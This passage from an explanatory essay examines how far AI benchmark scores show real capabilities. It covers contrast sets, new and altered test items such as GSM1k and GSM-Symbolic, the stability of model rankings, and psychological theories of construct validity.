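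The remaining questions are ones the models initially guessed wrong. On those left in MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating such scores as absolute measures or comparing them with scores from models that weren't used in the filtering.

The same effect shows up in MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions that Wang and colleagues selected partly for resistance to shortcuts. Models scored 5.2% on it from the text alone, far below chance. The score is that low because the selection favoured questions where the text leads these models to a wrong answer, not because the text carries no information. As with Humanity's Last Exam, some of those questions will be faulty. Wang and colleagues classified 70 errors and traced 29, the largest group, to problems with the items or data.

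A filtered benchmark may still contain strong cues. Researchers made GoldenSwag by removing flawed items from HellaSwag, and models without special training scored lower on it than on HellaSwag when given only the options. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

### Contrast sets

A contrast set keeps the original items and adds copies changed slightly so that a different answer is correct. A model that relies on a cue shared by both versions will give the same answer to both and get one wrong. Builders can therefore require a model to get both right before giving it credit.

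Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions, left the text alone, and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models relied on learned links between images and answers, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. But a model that ignored the image would have kept choosing the old answer and scored close to zero, so both models must have used many of the new images.

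Small changes can make an item harder or easier, which distorts the comparison between the original and changed versions. Contrast sets also reveal only the shortcuts their builders think to test for. If a builder always changes the image, the test won't show whether a model tends to pick the longest option.

### Free-response answers

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the correct one. On 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 from GPQA Diamond, good checking models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Evaluating models this way cost no more than using multiple choice, because models tend to write longer responses when given options.

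Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. "Which of these is true?" has no single answer on its own, and other questions are too vague. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions, and a larger share of those that remained were about science and mathematics, where answers are more often unique. On the GPQA Diamond questions they kept, scores fell by more than 20 points when the options were removed. Not all of that drop comes from lost shortcuts, since producing an answer is harder than recognising one, even for somebody who knows the subject. The ranking of models also changed, which could reflect the loss of shortcuts, the different task or both.

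A model might also fool the checker by giving a vague answer or several answers at once, a possibility Chandak and colleagues did not test. Removing the answer options also leaves any cues in the question. A model asked for the height of a refrigerator in a video can give a good estimate without watching the video, because most refrigerators are about the same height.

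## What happens to scores when the items are rewritten or replaced?

If a model owes part of its score to leaked answers or to quirks of particular items, the score should fall when somebody changes the items. Researchers change them in three ways:

| Test | What a fall can show | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| New items made by the original recipe | The old score depended partly on the old items | The new items are harder |
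| Altered versions of old items | The model relied on a detail that changed, such as the numbers | The change made the items harder or less clear |
| Items dated after the model's training | The model had seen the older items or similar ones | Newer items are harder or cover different topics |

A steady score on new items doesn't prove that a model has the wider ability. The model may do well only on items of the same kind, like the models trained on semantic duplicates.

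### Is the fall larger than chance?

Suppose a model scores 82% on 1,000 old items and 76% on 200 new ones. The standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n items:

- Old items: √(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000), or 1.21 points
- New items: √(0.76 × 0.24 / 200), or 3.02 points
- The gap between them: √(1.21² + 3.02²), or about 3.3 points

The 95% range for the six-point gap extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly −0.4 to 12.4 points. It includes zero, so the fall could be due to chance, but it also includes 12, so the result doesn't show that the model does as well on the new items. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of new items. With 400 of them, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, and a six-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

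Altered items allow a more sensitive comparison because each one can be paired with its original. Suppose a model answers 200 pairs, getting 20 right only in the original form and 8 right only in the altered form. The gap is again six points, but the items it got right both times or wrong both times no longer add noise. A split as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur by chance less than 4% of the time.

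### A second ImageNet test

Researchers had competed on the same ImageNet pictures for almost a decade, and many people suspected models had become fitted to those pictures because researchers kept whichever settings scored best on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

Recht and colleagues searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site the original builders had used, for photos uploaded in a similar period. Mechanical Turk workers saw 48 photos at a time and picked those that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers judged each photo. The new test has 10,000 photos, ten for each class. The team also made 2,000 new items for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks.

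Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop far too large to be due to chance with so many photos.

The order of the models hardly changed, however, and the newest models tended to lose less than older ones. Each point of improvement on the old test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet photos and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 pictures. If tuning explained the falls, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them.

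Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. To see how much the choice of photos mattered, they made another ImageNet test from the photos that workers had picked most often. Compared with the original test, models averaged 2.1 points higher on this one and 11.8 points lower on the main new test. The team had checked the labels in both new sets by hand, so choosing different correctly labelled photos changed the scores by about 14 points.

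This doesn't fully explain the fall. On average, 71% of workers picked an original photo and 73% picked one from the main new test, so by that measure the new photos were no harder. Recht and colleagues couldn't say which features made them difficult for models. They also acknowledge that if tuning had caused every model to lose about the same number of points, the results would look much the same.

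### GSM1k and new arithmetic problems

GSM1k does the same for GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems for Scale AI. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write an original one with a set number of steps, without using a chatbot. A second person then solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the team dropped the problem if the two answers differed.

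Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then discarded 170 of those so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, since models do worse with large numbers. It paid the workers about $180,000, or roughly $150 per finished problem.

The new problems don't seem harder than the old ones. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people, given 15 minutes for each benchmark, solved slightly more new problems (4.36 on average) than old ones (4.07).

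Some models still lost as much as 8 points. For a model that scores 80%, chance can easily produce a 3-point gap between sets of this size, but is unlikely to produce an 8-point gap. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's models did worse on the new GSM1k problems at almost every size. The strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost few or no points. Some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

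The developers of the models without a gap may have been more careful to keep GSM8K out of the training data. Or the models may have been good enough to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have taken that care with only its largest model.

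Leaked problems probably don't explain all the drops in score. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K text tended to have larger drops, but there were clear exceptions. Developers may also have trained models on similar problems, or used GSM8K scores to decide which version to release. A model whose score drops can still have some ability of its own. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

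### GSM-Symbolic and the objections to it

Researchers at Apple altered old problems instead of writing new ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made a harder variant by adding a detail that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Here are the results for five of their 25 models:

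| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |

Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that current models can't do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

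The falls in the third column are weak support for such a broad conclusion. Each model answered 5,000 new questions but only 100 originals. At a score of 88%, 100 questions leave a margin of error of more than six points, which is larger than Phi-3.5-mini's fall. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) tests each model separately and finds that only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better. Taken together, the models show weak evidence of a general fall.

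Two of those four significant results may come from errors in Apple's table. It lists the same score on the new questions, 74.6%, and the same spread for Llama3-8b and the version trained to follow instructions, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. The two Gemma-7b models match in the same way. Different models are very unlikely to agree so closely on 5,000 questions.

Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their result by comparing the average score on the 50 new sets with the original score, and they find a significant difference for nearly every model they show. But this test treats the original score as exact, even though the score on any single set of 100 questions will differ somewhat from the average. By the same test, about three-quarters of the 50 new sets would differ "significantly" from their own average. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the falls in score aren't significant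 if one accepts their critics' assumptions.

A better analysis accounts for which new questions came from which original. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, did this for 20 of the models and found significant changes in eight, while chance alone would produce about one. So the new versions were probably harder for some models, though not necessarily because those models couldn't reason.

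One reason is that the new versions contain larger numbers. In an example from ICLR Blogposts, the original question has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. In the new versions, the total is between 100 and 500 and the number of balls is between 85 and 200, so the template can't produce the original question. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that two of their models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly, but other models are less reliable. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the larger numbers, the effect was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases.

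The difference also depended on the prompt. For five of the eight models, it was no longer significant under any of four other prompts, two of which asked for a short Python program instead of a written solution. If a model can solve the new versions by writing a program, it can probably work out the steps, and its mistakes in written solutions probably come from something else, such as arithmetic.

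Scores fall much more when irrelevant details are added, and chance can't explain these drops. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. When asked how many kiwis Oliver has, o1-mini subtracted the five small ones.

That is clearly a mistake, but other added details may be ambiguous, since maths problems seldom mention a fact that doesn't matter. In March 2026, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 945 newly generated questions of this kind, because Apple hadn't released its own. Their scores again fell sharply. But on the 117 questions where another model, GPT-5.5, classified the added detail as truly irrelevant, their scores fell by two points at most, which could be due to chance. This filter may make the models look better than they are, because a detail that misleads GPT-5.5 is likely to mislead other models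 too.

Leading models now cope well with simple rewrites of school arithmetic problems, as Cheng and colleagues found when they tested 16 models from 2025. Familiarity still seems to matter in programming, since recent models did worse on SWE-bench Verified after Chen and colleagues disguised its software projects.

### The same problems in rare programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) changed much more than names and numbers. It tested five models on 80 programming problems in each of five deliberately strange languages. In Whitespace, for example, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, and a program in Shakespeare reads like a play. In principle, all five languages can express any calculation that Python can.

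The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The best result in a rare language was from GPT-5.4, which solved nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 with up to five attempts and feedback on its errors. All nine were among the 20 easiest. No model solved any of the other 60 problems in any of the five rare languages.

The models found a method in Python, so the fall in scores doesn't show that they lack the reasoning needed to find one. But many of the problems are standard exercises, such as calculating a factorial, so the perfect Python scores may partly reflect recall.

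GPT-5.4 seems to fail for different reasons in different languages. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its attempts broke the rules of the language and never ran, which suggests that it lacked knowledge of the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% broke the rules, while 35% to 60% ran but gave the wrong output. The model had usually recognised a suitable method but made mistakes carrying it out, such as moving one memory cell too far.

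Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the prompts included documentation for each language. Somebody who reasons well should be able to learn a small set of rules from a manual. Still, these languages would be awkward for anyone, so a fair comparison would be with skilled Python programmers given the same manual and the same number of attempts.

Sharma and Chopra link the low scores mainly to a lack of training text. GitHub lists about 685,000 projects under Python but 2,028 under Brainfuck. Among the five rare languages, though, the number of projects doesn't predict scores well. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects, and solved nothing in Whitespace, which has 125. The design of a language must matter too, so the 89-point gap reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. These results also predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so they don't show what the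 newest models can do.

### Items newer than the model

A model can't have trained on an item written after its training ended. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, keeps adding problems for this reason. A model may still have seen similar older problems, and an agent with web access may find the answer during the test.

A lower score on newer items doesn't prove that the model had seen the older ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini scored about 30 points lower on problems dated after its release than on SWE-bench Verified. Disguising the SWE-bench Verified problems lowered its score by only 11 points, so the newer problems are probably harder, and that probably explains much of the gap.

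Testing a second model with a different training date helps to separate the two explanations. Here is an invented example:

| | Problems from 2025 | Problems from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, trained on text up to the end of 2024 | 50% | 40% |
| Model B, trained on text up to the end of 2025 | 65% | 45% |

Model A was trained on neither set, so its ten-point fall suggests that the 2026 problems are harder. Model B fell by 20 points, and the extra ten suggest that it benefited from training on text from 2025. That text may have included the problems themselves, or it may have covered new software that the problems use, which would be a legitimate advantage.

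### Why rankings can survive when scores don't

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists common complaints about benchmarks, including that they give a skewed picture of what models can do. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts these complaints but argues that benchmarks have still been useful because they rank models reliably. The order of models on CIFAR-10 largely matches their order on ImageNet, which matches their order on many other image datasets. The accuracy figures don't carry over, even between similar datasets.

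This is a good reason to use benchmarks to choose between models, but a ranking doesn't show whether even the best model is good enough for a particular job. Somebody who picked an image classifier by its old ImageNet score would usually have made much the same choice with the new photos, but the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. On CIFAR-10, the best model stayed in first place while its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

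The ImageNet models had also learned from the same training pictures, but developers of language models choose their own training data, so one model may be much better prepared for a test than another. Suppose model A can solve 80% of a benchmark's items and model B can solve 76%. If B has memorised the answers to a random 30% of the items, it gets those right and 76% of the rest, so it scores 83.2% and beats A despite being the weaker model. If both had memorised the same 30%, A would score 86% and stay ahead.

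Preparation can realistically be this uneven. Some models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K and others scored no lower, so a lead of a few points on GSM8K could easily have been misleading. Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice before the test, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. That evens out familiarity with the task, but a model that has memorised particular answers may keep its advantage.

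Rankings that combine several tasks can change even when no model's answers do. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats A on a third, and the overall ranking uses each model's average place. A leads with an average of 1.33, against 1.67 for B. Then two weak models join the ranking, coming last on the first two tasks but finishing between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task and its average becomes 2, while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead.

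## When does a score justify saying that a model has a capacity?

A buyer can use a stable ranking to choose a model without knowing which ability made it rank first. Saying that the model can reason or do mathematics requires evidence about what produced the score and how the model would perform outside the benchmark.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, which is what a person or animal knows, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to study language. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". But someone who can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they never learned Mandarin lacks competence in the language.

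Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected the distinction between performance and competence. Psychologists who study infants rely on it. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, and probably drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

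A fair test can also confirm a difference in capacity. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because their vocal tract is the wrong shape, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

Firestone calls such comparisons "species-fair" and describes three ways to make them with programs that recognise images:

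- **Give the machine human limits.** Changes too small for people to see can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers required the changes to fool programs that saw through a simulated retina, the altered cats looked like dogs to people too, at least at a glance.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some programs label patterns of visual noise as, say, a crossword puzzle, but they have to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to pick from similar labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
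- **Fit the task to each.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a certain size, when they suddenly fail. Programs seemed to get worse only gradually, but researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit the programs, these failed suddenly too.

Some differences remain after such adjustments. Nine image-recognition networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance when they had to tell whether two shapes were the same. Firestone thinks this difference is deep. The networks are much older than today's models, but the reasoning still holds. A failure on a test adjusted for the machine is better evidence that an ability is missing than a failure on a test designed for people.

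Similar obstacles explain two other low scores. Phi-4-Reasoning did poorly on GSM8K because of the format of its replies, and GPT-4o did poorly on medical picture questions because it usually refused to guess. Neither score is strong evidence about the model's competence.

A fair comparison also requires a realistic view of human performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes anthropofabulation, the bias of judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, for instance, so a model doesn't need 100% to match them.

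### What it takes to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They leave open whether a model is an agent that can try in the ordinary sense. They illustrate what an account of capability needs with an imagined person who has to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

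One correct judgement could be luck, so Kevin has to succeed with a range of vases. A program that chose every word fragment at random could, by luck, give any answer a language model has ever given, but hardly anyone would say it had an ability.

Kevin also keeps his ability in a badly lit room, even if he makes more mistakes there. For a language model, the prompt is a similar test condition. Asking a model to write out its steps often raises its score, and Harding and Sharadin take this to mean that the test draws out the ability better, not that the ability itself has changed.

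Finally, Kevin's success must not be a coincidence. He may have seen these vases before and memorised which were fake, which corresponds to contamination. Or he may be sorting them by condition when the forgeries happen to be the battered ones, which corresponds to a shortcut. Harding and Sharadin also give a simpler example. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding anything.

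This last requirement conflicts with the view that a model can do a task if it does it reliably under some set of conditions, which Harding and Sharadin believe is the working view of most researchers. A model that reliably gave the right answers only when the prompt contained them all would meet that standard.

Harding and Sharadin would accept that Kevin can detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase, or used a simple rule that was right about all of them. If he worked only with a collection he had memorised, they might say that he has the ability in that setting. A shortcut therefore undermines a claim of ability only if the claim covers cases where the shortcut fails. For instance, a model that relies on word overlap can't tell in general whether one sentence follows from another.

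The condition "if it tried" is the hard part to check in practice. When a model gets a sum wrong, it may be unable to add, or it may have been doing something else, such as continuing a familiar-looking text. Harding and Sharadin allow evidence from inside the model, such as whether it tracks the quantities in a problem. An evaluator who sees only the answers has to vary the prompts and items instead, and judge which explanation fits the pattern of successes and failures.

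### Methods that people don't use

Millière and Rathkopf (2026) warn against two mistakes in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. One is to overlook obstacles that lower a model's score even though the model has the ability, which is also Firestone's concern. The other, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's way of solving a task because people solve it differently.

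Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, cites work by Kantamneni and Tegmark showing that language models use trigonometry to add numbers. Schoolchildren don't add that way, but this doesn't show that the models can't add, since a pocket calculator also adds differently from a schoolchild. A more useful test is whether the method also works for numbers the model hasn't seen. The word-overlap rule fails that kind of test, which makes it a bad rule whether a model or a person uses it.

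Scores are harder to interpret when a model uses an unfamiliar method. Freiesleben points out that when people hear that somebody reasons well, they expect related abilities too. Firestone mentions a program that solved university-level mathematics problems but got 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 wrong, a sum that anyone who can do university mathematics could surely do. If we accept that a model's method is real, we therefore can't assume that the model will have the same weak points as a person.

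### Can a fixed set of items show a general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, say that a score can't justify saying that a model has a capacity. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues think that benchmarks of "visual understanding" or "language understanding" also can't contain everything they are supposed to cover, because any dataset is finite and comes from a particular place and time.

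Raji and colleagues give ImageNet as one example. One of its creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but about 45% of its images in 2011 came from the United States. Another example is GLUE, a set of English tests meant to measure general language understanding. Its builders asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down partly by practical criteria such as licensing. They did not base the choice on a theory of what language understanding consists of. Raji and colleagues argue that doing well on all the GLUE tasks shows only that a model can do those tasks.

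Someone could reply that all evidence about abilities is finite, and that a limited sample can still support a general conclusion. A driving test covers a few streets on one afternoon, and we conclude from it that the person can drive.

As Raji and colleagues argue, a sample supports a conclusion about a larger group only if somebody has defined the group and drawn from it systematically. Driving examiners know roughly what driving involves, but nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, and benchmark builders mostly use whatever material is available. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for concrete tasks with a clear context, so they would presumably accept a driving test. Their argument rules out treating one dataset as proof of a general ability. It doesn't show that models lack general abilities, or that many different kinds of evidence couldn't support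 the claim that a model has one.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go much further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because human intelligence comes from a kind of complex system that no computer model can adequately capture. They dismiss rising benchmark scores as largely the result of contamination, faulty tests and deliberate optimisation.

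But a contaminated score is only weak evidence that a model has an ability, and it doesn't show that the ability is missing. Landgrebe and Smith also contrast scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with roughly 23% on the newer SWE-Bench Pro, though they concede that the newer tasks are harder. By the time they wrote this in October 2026, the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro had passed 80%. Many of those tasks were faulty and some fixes may have leaked, so the rise doesn't prove general ability either. Their case has to rest on the impossibility argument, which benchmark results can't establish or replace.

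### Fitting the claim to the evidence

Researchers who draw on the theory of psychological testing argue that a score can be informative without proving general ability. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They find it fairly reasonable to conclude that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, since the problems draw on similar techniques. The claim that it has reached the level of human experts in mathematical reasoning needs far more support.

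They ask for different kinds of evidence depending on the gap between what the test measured and what the claim says:

| Kind of validity | Question about the Olympiad score |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the problems cover what mathematical reasoning involves? |
| Criterion | Does the score predict results on an accepted measure or in later use? |
| Construct | Does the test capture reasoning, all of it and nothing else? |
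| External | Does the skill carry over to other formats and settings? |
| Consequential | What happens if people act on the score, for instance by training models only for such contests? |

Researchers can check the textbook claim directly by giving the system the textbook questions. No one can observe reasoning directly, so the broader claim needs several of these kinds of evidence.

A weakness of this approach is that it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that no single checklist can settle validity, so a company could present two or three favourable results and declare its claim supported, while a critic could always demand another study. They reply that psychologists have been improving intelligence tests for over a century and still haven't finished, and that people have to make decisions in the meantime. The European Union's AI Act, for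 example, mentions benchmarks as one way to identify models that pose systemic risk. An open-ended standard is still useful if it requires people to state their claims precisely enough that someone could show them to be false.

### Is broad success enough?

On a third view, a model that succeeds at nearly all common tasks has the ability in the only sense that matters, regardless of how it does them. A firm that needs invoices checked gains nothing from knowing whether the model "really" reasons about them. This view fits part of Harding and Sharadin's account, since they would credit Kevin with an ability if he had memorised every vase. Salaudeen and colleagues note that changes to training methods that raise scores on several benchmarks also tend to help on new, practical tasks.

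Spiesberger and colleagues' objection applies here too. A model prepared for every common task may still fail at an unfamiliar one, as GPT-5.4 did with rare programming languages. Defenders can answer that people also fail outside their experience.

There is evidence that models can handle some unfamiliar material. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models, including GPT-4o, and asked them to write text that followed the rules. The prompts contained no examples of correct output, and the rules often required wording that would be very unlikely in ordinary text. Each model produced 50 responses per rule. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly.

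Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models don't rely only on which words tend to occur together. The researchers don't claim to have shown humanlike understanding, and performance varied a lot between models. The experiment makes it more plausible that models can succeed on unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't show how unfamiliar those tasks can be.

The broad-success view is therefore convincing for claims about common tasks. It can't support a claim about unfamiliar tasks unless success on one kind of task predicts success on another, and researchers can measure whether it does.

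### Two mathematics tests and a reading test

If two tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. This is called convergent validity. Tests of different abilities should be less closely related, which is called discriminant validity. Suppose researchers give the same 100 models two mathematics tests and a reading test. These are three invented sets of correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

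| Pair of tests | Mathematics stands apart | Everything rises together | Mathematics tests disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics A and mathematics B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Mathematics A and reading | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics B and reading | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.30 |

The results support the idea of a separate mathematical ability if scores on the two mathematics tests correlate more strongly with each other than with scores in other subjects. If the two sets of mathematics scores don't correlate, at least one of the tests measures something else. Test A scores correlate with reading scores, so the test may consist of long word problems that are difficult mainly because the text is hard to understand.

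When everything rises together, the two mathematics tests agree with each other, but they agree with the reading test almost as well. The scores might reflect some general quality, such as the size of the model. Suppose that size, measured as the logarithm of the number of parameters, has a correlation of 0.9 with each test. If r is the original correlation between two tests, the correlation that remains after allowing for size is

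(r − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²).

For the two mathematics tests this is 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47. For reading it is only 0.05 with test A and 0.11 with test B, so size had hidden a separate mathematical ability.

Correlations can also mislead. If the longest option is usually correct in both mathematics tests, models that exploit this will do well on both, and the tests will seem to converge. A partial-input baseline could expose the problem. Shallow generalization has the opposite effect, since a model that improves on only one of the tests weakens the correlation between them. If every model scores close to 100%, the correlations are largely uninformative because the scores hardly differ.

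### Looking for abilities in 4,395 models

Kearns, who also co-wrote the review of 445 benchmarks, analysed real scores in this way in a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025). The data cover 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic problems.

The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. Correlations ranged from 0.11, between a task about sports and a set of puzzles about who is lying, to 0.93, between two tasks that involve recalling details from a list. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

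To look for the abilities behind the scores, Kearns used factor analysis, a method psychologists apply to human tests. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, plus error:

score = (weight 1 × ability 1) + (weight 2 × ability 2) + … + error

The computer uses only the scores to estimate the weights and abilities that fit them best. Ilić and Gignac had earlier used this method on 591 models and found that one broad factor, which they called artificial general ability, accounted for 65.6% of the variation. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size.

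Kearns therefore built a version in which model size influences the abilities and the abilities influence the scores. It also assumes that as ability grows, scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. In the usual straight-line version, a single factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation. In the new version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns links the first to simple counting and parsing, the second to tasks that need several steps or a sense of things like sarcasm, and the third to keeping track of a changing situation.

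Kearns says that including size shows the single dominant factor to be an illusion. But the thesis also includes a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size, and it split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, so the result doesn't show that the factor was just size. All three new factors are also related to size.

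Predicting scores on a new task is a better test of whether the estimated abilities are real. Kearns left out one task at a time, used the weaker 80% of models to learn how that task related to the abilities, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the main rival method and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The new method beat its rival on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap in average error between the two methods comes from a single task.

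The thesis gives good evidence that several benchmark scores together predict a new score much better than model size does, but weaker evidence for three particular abilities. Kearns acknowledges that all the tasks come from one multiple-choice collection with rather artificial problems, and that the analysis can't show that an ability causes a score. The leaderboard sample of 4,395 models probably includes many close relatives of the same few, so it is less informative than its size suggests.

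### Starting from a theory of abilities

Kearns inferred the abilities from the scores. Freiesleben wants researchers to begin with a nomological network, which is a theory of how abilities relate to one another and to the tests that measure them. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl proposed the idea in 1955. In such a network, "reasoning" is defined by its relations to other abilities and to tests, much as a chess piece is defined by its moves rather than its material.

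Freiesleben prefers this account of validity to two others. On Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models, because research on their inner workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours. On Messick and Kane's account, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies how people interpret and use a score. Freiesleben objects that this does too little to define reasoning.

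For a reasoning benchmark, the proposal has four steps:

1. State which tasks make up reasoning, such as continuing a number sequence or completing a logical argument, and how reasoning relates to other abilities.
2. Build a test for each task, and check that it covers the task well and agrees with independent tests of the same task.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and check that its correlations with other abilities match the theory. Reasoning should go with working memory, for example, but not with emotional intelligence.
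4. If the results and the theory conflict, revise one or both.

Freiesleben would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities, so that "reasoning" keeps roughly the meaning people expect. Kearns considers it a mistake to apply such a theory to language models, which, unlike people, have scaling laws and contaminated training data. Some evidence supports Kearns. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort leaderboard tasks into the theory's abilities and couldn't get an acceptable fit. But nobody had designed those tasks to measure these abilities, so the poor fit could be due to the tests rather than the theory.

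Freiesleben would suspect the tests first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable for now, but if researchers always blame the tests, no result can count against the theory. The proposal is also purely conceptual so far, and nobody has built a reasoning benchmark by following all four steps. Borsboom's objection that no correlation is large enough to prove a cause still applies. Freiesleben accepts this but argues that if abilities do cause scores, the expected correlations should at least exist. If they are missing, either the test or the theory is wrong.

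### 100% or 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the result from ARC Prize, which runs the test and verified the score. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

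The model was the same in both runs, so the gap of almost 30 points comes from the conditions. In Firestone's terms, the 70.3% understates Astra's competence if the standard setup hindered it, for instance by mishandling its notes or replies. Adapting the setup would then be like giving infants a test that doesn't depend on their hands.

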